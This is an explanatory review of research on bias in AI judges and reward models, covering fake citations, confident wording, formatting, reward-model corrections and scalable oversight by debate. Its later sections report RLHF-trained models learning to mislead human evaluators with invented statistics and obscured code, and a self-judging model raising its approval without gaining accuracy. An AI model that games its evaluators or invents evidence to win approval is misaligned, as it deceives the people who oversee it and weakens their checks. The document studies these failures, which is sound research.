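According to Sajeva and Merialdo's survey of audits of AI-assisted peer review, models gave higher ratings to papers with renowned authors or elite institutions, even when they had the full text. In a simulation with GPT-4o-mini, identical manuscripts were more likely to be rejected when they came from a less prestigious institution. Another audit, of acceptance decisions based on abstracts, found only modest effects. One study found that the final marks looked fair while the model's hidden internal scores still favoured senior researchers and elite institutions. A whole-number scale can hide such a preference. If a judge's internal score for a paper is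 4.3 under one name and 3.8 under another, both round to 4, but the difference would matter if an editor used the unrounded scores to rank papers.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) attached references to claims in 220,564 prompts and varied the prestige of the journal and the nationality suggested by the author's name. Neither made a noticeable difference to seven models, but adding a reference, whether real or invented, increased hallucination. Invented references attached to true claims increased it most, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The study measured hallucination rather than marks, but it suggests that the presence of a reference can affect a model more than the name on it.

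### Judges that reason before the verdict

A model that reasons through a question before answering should depend less on who endorses an answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. In the factual part, each model acted as a judge on questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. It had to choose the right answer from ten options after reading a statement that lent authority to a wrong one.

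The statement lowered the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 84 to 73 percent. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that is not a reasoning model, fell from 64 to 42 percent. Reasoning helped most where the judge could calculate the answer. R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics but 17 in history, about as many as V3. When R1 cannot derive a date or an event, it can check the authority only against its memory.

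A smaller reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's output, did not share the benefit. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 38 percent, compared with 57 to 43 percent for ordinary Llama. But the reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics without any added cue ranged from 37 to 57 percent across the paper's experiments, so its 19-point drop is not a reliable measurement.

On preference data, citing an expert sometimes seemed to make judges less likely to choose an answer. In one dataset, adding an expert citation to the worse answer raised R1's accuracy from 68 to 81 percent and GPT-4o's from 66 to 80. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation may prompt a judge to check more carefully. GPT-4o's gain may not be real, because it scored between 76 and 80 percent on the same dataset in the paper's three other experiments before any bias was added. R1's gain is more convincing,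 since its scores before any bias was added in those experiments were 67 to 73 percent. CALM's pairs came partly from the same dataset, so some of the changes it counted may also have been judges switching away from the answer with the reference.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a thinking mode made judges more robust against all the biases it tested, including a bias towards answers labelled with the name of a well-known AI system. The paper did not test invented references.

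Newer models still make mistakes when references support a false answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 questions that invite common misconceptions. A language model added invented studies and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. For example, it cited a named 2021 paper for the claim that phones die if they charge past 100 percent. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2 percent, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0 percent, which is no better than chance.

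These figures don't show how much harm the references did, because the judges never saw the original pairs. The language model had also rewritten the correct answers to sound casual, so their wording counted against them as well as the references in the wrong answers. In one pair, the question is what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The "correct" answer is that there is no link between the vaccine and autism, but with "not totally sure though" added. The "wrong" answer is that Wakefield documented a link in *The Lancet* in 1998. He did publish that claim, and the journal later retracted it, so a judge that prefers the "wrong" answer may be reading the question literally.

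### Warnings and second looks

The cheapest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Yin and colleagues told the judges that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct, and that a casual answer may still be right. In a separate test, they had each judge examine its own verdict for authority bias and then decide again. They also tried an existing 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in judges, though not this kind. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts:

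| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Trained bias detector | Self-critique | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

The warning corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, and self-critique corrected 28. In a typical failure, Claude recognised in its critique that the reference was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique also depended on the prompt naming the bias. When the prompt asked about "any systematic bias" instead, Claude's accuracy rose by only 2 points, to 80.8 percent.

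In this benchmark, the answer with references is always wrong. A judge that rejected every answer with a reference would score 100 percent, so the gains may partly reflect a new bias against references. That would be harmful in practice, because real references are useful evidence. A fairer test would include pairs in which the correct answer has the references, to check whether the warning makes judges reject it.

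Wang and colleagues tried similar remedies on their chemistry questions, where false authority had cut the five models' average accuracy from 55 to 39 percent. Accuracy rose to 53 percent with a prompt telling the models to check experts' claims for themselves, to 51 percent with five worked examples, and to 55 percent with a general request to reflect on possible bias. On a preference dataset, where authority had lowered accuracy by only one point, worked examples raised it from 64 to 78 percent. Nearly all of that gain must therefore come from something other than removing authority bias.

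Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging a program. This reduced the average effect of their six misleading changes on its verdicts from 8.4 to 4.1 points for wrong code, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct code. The model's accuracy on programs without misleading changes fell from 71.6 to 66.8 percent, a drop larger than either reduction.

### Evidence before the verdict

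Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter procedure. It forces the judge to collect its evidence before it can express a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each text, and quotes the passage that supports each note.
2. It can no longer change the notes, and must use only them to score each text from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
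3. The scores are added up to decide the winner, and the explanation has to refer to the notes.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. The researchers compared the procedure with asking the judge for a verdict directly and with asking it to consider the four criteria first.

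In one test, the judges saw two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program, first with false source labels and then with correct ones. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Considering the criteria first made little difference (76 to 82 percent), but the evidence-first procedure reduced changes to between 5 and 22 percent.

Ties partly explain this, since a judge that rates both summaries equal has no preference to reverse. Without labels, the evidence-first judges declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of cases, while those that gave a direct verdict almost never did. But judges that considered the criteria first also declared ties in 71 to 84 percent of cases, and they still changed their verdicts when the labels changed. Fixing the notes in advance therefore seems to have an effect beyond producing ties.

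Tapwal and colleagues also gave one summary a credible-looking badge that carried no information. They report what share of the changed verdicts moved towards the badged summary. With direct verdicts this share was about 1.00 in three of the five models, and with the evidence-first procedure it ranged from near zero to 0.63. The share does not show how many verdicts changed, and would be 1.00 even if the badge changed only two verdicts in 100, both in favour of the badged summary. The study gives no confidence intervals. A judge that called every pair a tie would also look perfectly robust, so testing whether the procedure still finds the better text would require pairs with a clear difference in quality.

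Collecting evidence first may help less against invented references. A judge can check a summary against the document it summarises, but when grading an ordinary answer, it might copy a fake reference into its notes as evidence of accuracy. To avoid this, it would have to look up whether the work exists and supports the claim. Author labels are easier to deal with because they can be left out of the prompt, just as journals hide authors' names from reviewers.

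## Formatting and confident wording in reward models

Confident wording, headings and technical vocabulary are part of the answer itself, unlike an author's name. They matter most when a reward model grades the answer, because developers train other models to get high scores from it.

### From preferences to scores

A reward model learns from preference data by giving each answer a score, r. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose:

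P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that 88 percent of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of this pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

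The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

The training loss depends on which answer the rater chose, not on why, so a reward model can lower it by rewarding any feature that is more common in chosen answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether an answer was structured would minimise its loss by giving structured answers a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points.

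A real reward model's score also depends on the content. If structured answers tend to have better content, a model that is worse at judging content has to rely more on structure, such as lists.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In preference training, developers use the scores to train the language model to write high-scoring answers more often.

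### Confident answers and expressions of doubt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether human raters notice errors in confident answers. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told them to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request:

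| Instruction to the model | Factually wrong according to crowdworkers (%) | Factually wrong according to the researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers caught only about a tenth of the errors in authoritative answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 answers per instruction, so the increase from 20.3 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the sample size nor these differences explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the authoritative answers.

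A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, though writers of good answers may have more reason to sound sure. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters in four public preference datasets disliked expressions of doubt and liked plain statements best. Expressions such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen answers and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. Emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain" were also slightly less common in chosen answers, at 2.72 percent compared with 2.95 percent in rejected ones.

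But a plain statement also sounds confident. In another experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with a plain opening nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers with an emphatic opening. So raters who only dislike expressions of doubt can still teach a model to sound sure of everything.

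Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on these datasets. It gave plain replies an average of 4.03 points, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to raters choosing the plain one 99.7 percent of the time. In the datasets, the preference for plain answers was only about 9 percent. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because answers in the datasets also differed in content, while these short replies differed mainly in their opening phrase.

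In the same study, the original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than emphatic confidence, and the versions with preference training did the reverse. An intermediate version of GPT-3 trained only on example instructions still expressed doubt more often, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

A reward model should score a correct answer higher without a hedge, because the plain answer is more useful, and a wrong answer higher with one, because the hedge warns the reader. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on this, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge, so a model trained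 on their scores would learn to state wrong answers confidently.

The oldest of the five reward models is the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, and the problem persisted in the four newer ones.

### Lists, bold text and jargon

A reward model can learn to favor formatting from very little data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained one on preference data after removing every answer with bold text or lists. They then tested it on pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. It scored the bold version higher in 57.5 percent of pairs and the list version higher in 51 percent. Next, they added training pairs in which the formatted answer was always marked as better. When bold pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the preference for bold rose to 88 percent. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5 percent.

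Such a small share was enough partly because the two answers in each added pair had the same content, so the model could lower its loss on them only by rewarding the formatting. Also, no other training pair contradicted that pattern. Ordinary preference data is messier, and formatting usually comes with differences in content.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, chose answers with a link 87 percent of the time, while human voters showed no such preference. A link suggests that an answer has a source, as did the invented references that affected other judges.

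Unlike these tests, *RM-Bench* (2024) shows whether formatting can outweigh a mistake. It compares good and bad answers in different styles. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer. Both answers come in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. In the three "hard" pairs, the bad answer has the more elaborate style. Even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on these pairs.

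A reward model that scores near 50 percent on the hard pairs may be influenced about equally by style and content, rather than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a model that relies on length or Markdown does well on easy pairs, in which the good answer is also the more elaborate one, and badly on hard ones. If it ignored content entirely, it would get nearly all the hard pairs wrong.

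In *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), five open reward models, most of them from 2024, averaged 52.5 percent on the hard pairs. The newest did best, at 60 percent, although it was also the smallest. On another set of pairs, taken from public votes in which style conflicted with the voters' choice, the five models matched the voters' choice only 32.8 percent of the time. This test exaggerates the problem, because selecting votes that go against style also selects careless votes.

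*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with people on the same texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. In one example, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" became a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The language model then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and a reward model's scores could not simply reflect traces of rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

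The researchers tested four reward models and three model judges. The models preferred the more structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs and the longer version in 60.1 percent. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people more than half of the time on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance, but only about 15 percent of the time on structure.

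The reward models' preference for jargon comes partly from their training data, in which raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one answer in a pair contained it. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed it more when little else differed. They may also have liked it less because technical terms in ordinary answers often come from writers who know the subject, whereas rewriting adds the terms without adding any knowledge. If so, jargon was a fair sign of quality in the training data, and it became a shortcut when the reward models also favored it in answers that were no better.

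The percentages don't show how large the bonus for each feature was. If two answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.01 points decides the comparison as surely as a bonus of 5. A reward model whose slight preference for lists exactly matched its raters' could therefore choose the list every time. The size of the bonus matters when answers also differ in quality, as they do in the hard pairs of *RM-Bench* and in actual use.

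### When a preference for layout is deserved

It is reasonable for a reward model to give layout some weight, because layout can affect how useful people find an answer. Someone following a recipe finds the next step faster in a numbered list, and someone comparing three phones may want a table. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as did people who had to justify their choices in writing.

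The two formatting studies define an unbiased reward model differently. Zhang and colleagues expect it to choose the formatted version half of the time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues expect it to choose that version as often as people do. A reward model that always matches people's preference for lists would therefore count as biased in the first study and calibrated in the second.

Human preference is a good standard for readability, because readers know what they find easy to read, but a poor one for accuracy. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most errors in confident answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and models rate deliberately flawed answers, and some answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reward model should therefore use layout to choose between answers of similar quality, but should not let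 good layout make up for an error.

The evidence for layout also has limits. The questions on structure were single sentences from chatbot users. A list may suit such questions better than it suits a request for an argument, where readers need to see how the points connect. The study measured which version people preferred, not whether they understood or remembered more of it.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

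A simple calculation shows what a bonus for style does when a reward model has many answers to choose from. Suppose that each answer has a quality Q and a style S, and that the reward model scores it as

R = Q + bS

Here b is the weight the reward model gives to style. Q and S are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of R is then √(1 + b²). The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an expected reward of 1.77 × √(1 + b²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + b²) of that reward comes from quality, which gives

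expected quality = 1.77 / √(1 + b²)

expected style = 1.77 × b / √(1 + b²)

| Weight on style (b) | Expected quality of the selected answer | Expected style of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

When the reward model weights style as much as quality, the answer it selects is still much better than average, but its style is equally far above average. To get back to a quality of 1.77, the model would have to choose from nearly 100 answers instead of 16. A style weight of 0.2 lowers quality by only 2 percent but already makes the style noticeably stronger, so a developer who tracked only quality might not notice the bias.

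The calculation leaves out several things. Good answers may also have good layout, in which case rewarding style does less harm. If quality and style have a correlation of 0.5, the expected quality for b = 1 is 1.53 instead of 1.25. Some style is useful to the reader, so part of bS may belong in Q. A real reward model also measures quality with errors, and its weight on style can vary between questions.

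When a reward model is used for selection, it can only choose among answers the language model has already written, while training with it changes what the language model writes. Adding bold text is easier than learning more facts, so training may increase stylistic features much faster than it improves quality. Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people.

To test how training with reward models affects formatting, Zhang and colleagues had reward models rank five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the top-ranked answer to the bottom-ranked one. Bold text and lists became more common with every reward model, including the one trained on data without formatted answers. The effect was stronger when the language model wrote new answers between rounds of training and the reward model scored those as well. With this method, one round on 20,000 prompts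 added about as much formatting as a single run on 60,000 prompts without new answers.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on length. When they trained the small model Qwen3-4B with an unmodified reward model, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, found more unnecessary text in the new answers and rated their quality only slightly higher, at 4.29 out of 10 compared with 4.24 before training.

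### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. The votes are preference data, so a developer can tune a model to win them, just as it would tune one to earn a high reward.

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on LMArena's ranking. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, Meta acknowledged that it had used an "experimental chat version" rather than the model it had released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policies and added the released model to the ranking.

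The experimental version of Meta's Maverick fell from second to fifth place under style control, LMArena's method of adjusting for length and formatting. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, introduced style control. An ordinary ranking applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers, giving each model a strength β that best explains its wins and losses. Style control adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

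P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B))

Here s measures an answer's style, and γ is the weight voters give to style. In practice there is one term for length and others for Markdown features. A regression on the votes estimates the model strengths β and the style weights γ together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in style, so the same two models meet with different gaps in length and formatting. The site then ranks models by β alone.

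Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of votes, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41 in the formula. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this lead, A's strength is 0.11 higher than B's. If their answers had the same style, A would win about 53 percent of votes.

The regression can adjust only for the features it includes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and how positive an answer sounds, since a chatty tone can also win votes. The regression can also adjust too much. If an answer is longer because it explains more, voters may be rewarding the explanation, but the regression will attribute their votes to length. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that positive answers might also be better ones.

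The dispute doesn't prove that style can earn a model a high rank, though it is often taken as proof. The experimental version of Maverick fell from second to fifth under style control for length and Markdown, which suggests that length and formatting helped it. But the gap of 30 places between the two versions is much larger, and style control explains little of it. The experimental version may have gained more from its tone, which style control doesn't measure, or it may have given better answers. Ranks also exaggerate small differences where many models have similar scores. Measuring the effect of style would require rewriting the experimental version's answers in the released version's style, or the reverse, and asking people to vote again.

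### Corrections and their costs

Researchers have tried to correct the training data, the training method and the finished reward model. The table shows the main results:

| Correction | Effect | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete training pairs that contain bold text or lists (Zhang and colleagues) | Preference for bold fell from 89 to 49 percent, and for lists from 92.5 to 52.5 | Lost 57 percent of the data; accuracy on hard chat questions fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent |
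| Learn a separate score for formatting (Zhang and colleagues) | Preference for bold fell to 50.5 percent, and for lists to 53 | Little loss of accuracy after a change to the method |
| Add counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent | Disagreement about structure rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent |
| Remove a direction for length (Fein and colleagues) | Average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent |
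| Edit the weights that produce the score (Liu and colleagues) | Accuracy on the hard *RM-Bench* pairs rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent | Allowed a limited loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data |

The separate formatting score works much like style control. During training, the reward model gives each answer a quality score and a formatting score, and learns to predict the rater's choice from their sum. A second loss penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. Developers discard the formatting score after training. The method at first damaged the reward model, because bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable. Grouping together the pairs that contained formatting solved most of this problem. Like style control, the method may also remove credit for good content that comes with good layout.

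Training on counterfactual pairs reduces a reward model's preference for features that don't make an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers that both had little of a feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed.

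In these added pairs, however, the feature always appears in the worse answer, so a reward model can learn to penalize it. This probably happened with structure, since the original reward models preferred structured answers as often as people did, but after the training they preferred them less often than people did.

Such corrections can overshoot, as they have with length. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. The oldest reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, were less likely to choose it when it was padded. In terms of the calculation with 16 answers, their b had become negative, and a b of −1 reduces quality as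 much as a b of 1.

Fein and colleagues then corrected reward models that were already trained. They computed a direction for length from padded and concise answers, and removed it the way Kumar and Chopra had removed theirs for authority. The corrected reward models were right 62.8 percent of the time when choosing the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, up from 62.1 percent. The gain should be small, because the average correlation between length and reward among these solutions was only 0.076 before the correction. In the simple calculation, a correlation of that size would reduce quality by less than 1 percent.

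The correction passed a test showing that accuracy on RewardBench 2 had not fallen by more than 5 points, which is a lenient standard because only about 5 points separated the top five reward models on the leaderboard. The same approach failed with sycophancy because removing a direction for agreement with the user also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Liu and colleagues edited only the final weights of a reward model, which turn its activations into a score. Their method prepares separate edits for features such as length, formatting, confidence and hedging. For each new set of answers, it applies the edits for the features that seem to influence the scores most, without needing to know which answers people prefer. When they trained Qwen3-4B with an edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality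 at 4.53 instead of 4.29. A small Llama model also wrote shorter answers, with no real change in quality. These ratings come from another model, which may itself be biased toward certain styles.

Confidence is harder to correct for than length because it can carry real information about whether an answer is right. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence more often when the answer was right. For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, the correlation was 0.18, and removing the directions for the three labels raised it to 0.39. For a model of the same size based on Llama, removing them lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. The Llama model's preference for confidence had partly reflected which answers were correct, and the correction removed that along with the bias. Removing only half of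 the directions left the Llama model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353.

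## Debates and other oversight by a weaker judge

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. The supervisor may be a person with too little time or expertise, or a weaker model standing in for one. Authority cues threaten this kind of supervision because training can teach a system to produce them. The argument has five steps:

1. The judge cannot check everything in an answer.
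2. It therefore relies partly on authority cues, such as statistics, references and a confident tone.
3. Developers train the system on the judge's verdicts.
4. The system's answers gain the cues, whether or not the answers are right.
5. The cues lose their diagnostic value, and the judge accepts more wrong answers.

Suppose a system is right half of the time, and 60 percent of its right answers contain a statistic but only 20 percent of its wrong ones do. A judge who accepts exactly the answers with a statistic decides correctly 70 percent of the time. If training raises the two figures to 95 and 90 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.06, and the same judge is correct only 52.5 percent of the time. The share of answers that the judge accepts rises from 40 to 92.5 percent, so a developer who tracked only the approval rate would think the system had improved greatly.

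The experiments with invented references and author labels tested step 2. They also showed that judges rarely mention the label that influenced them, so someone reading a judge's explanations may not notice that step 4 is happening. Step 5 does not always follow, because the likelihood ratio stays high if a cue is much harder to attach to a wrong answer than to a right one.

### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

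*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested steps 3 to 5 on people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form of preference training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

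The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the collection, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

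| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' answers hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of all answers after training, which is worse than chance. They took no less care than before, using the full three minutes both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

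Some of what the models learned fits step 4 well. One trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Other changes had little to do with authority. The trained models contradicted themselves less, picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support their answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read. Wen and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed.

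Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the original paper's training unrealistic. Neither reward model was given the passage, so each could judge whether an answer was right only by how the argument sounded. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which was too little to settle the question in almost nine cases out of ten. It could therefore gain much more by sounding right than by reading carefully.

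When Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes and supplied the full passages, accuracy rose above 70 percent. But they also switched to a newer Llama model and asked for the reasoning before the answer, so the passages may not explain the whole gain, and they did not repeat the test on people. Wen and colleagues reply that people in a hurry cannot check a long passage either. The dispute is about step 1. The reward models in the original study could not check anything against the passage, while the one in the rerun could check everything. Most real supervision falls between the two, and these results cannot show how limited checking must be before the problem appears.

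A later experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar gap between approval and accuracy with a model as the judge. The small model Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training it on these verdicts raised the share of answers it accepted from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Adding other judges would not have helped much. After one round of training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

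The gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth shrank to between 9 and 13 points when the model worked step by step. But the model then started with 76 to 88 percent of its answers right, which left few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The effect was also weaker when Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. Before training, it accepted only 13 percent of its own wrong answers, while Qwen accepted 65 percent.

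### Two debaters and a hidden story

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help a judge who cannot check an answer alone. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks the winner. A debater can win by exposing errors in the other side's case, so the judge needs to check only the points in dispute. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, the right answer should usually win.

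In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge did not. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and could quote from the story. A program compared every quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if it matched. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

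The researchers also tested what they call consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half of the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Judge | No help (%) | Consultancy (%) | Debate (%) | With the story (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 |

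The last figure for people comes from an earlier study. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of that study's unhurried readers had answered correctly, so people with the story would probably score higher than 89 percent on them. Even so, a debate of 900 words or less gave people most of what they needed to answer questions about a story they had not read.

To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 32 versions of each and had a model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This selection is a mild substitute for training, like choosing the best of 16 answers with a reward model, so it tests steps 3 to 5. As the risk argument predicts, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. In debate, arguments for right answers improved more, so more persuasive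 debaters made the judge more accurate.

Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training had made the consultants good at defending right answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The same kind of selection had the opposite effect in debate, which is the study's best evidence that an opponent matters. However, the judge's only disadvantage was not having the story.

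### Smaller gains on other tasks

A judge without the text benefits from someone who can quote it, but it is less clear that debate helps a judge who has all the information and reasons less well than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks that included reading, mathematics, logic and questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

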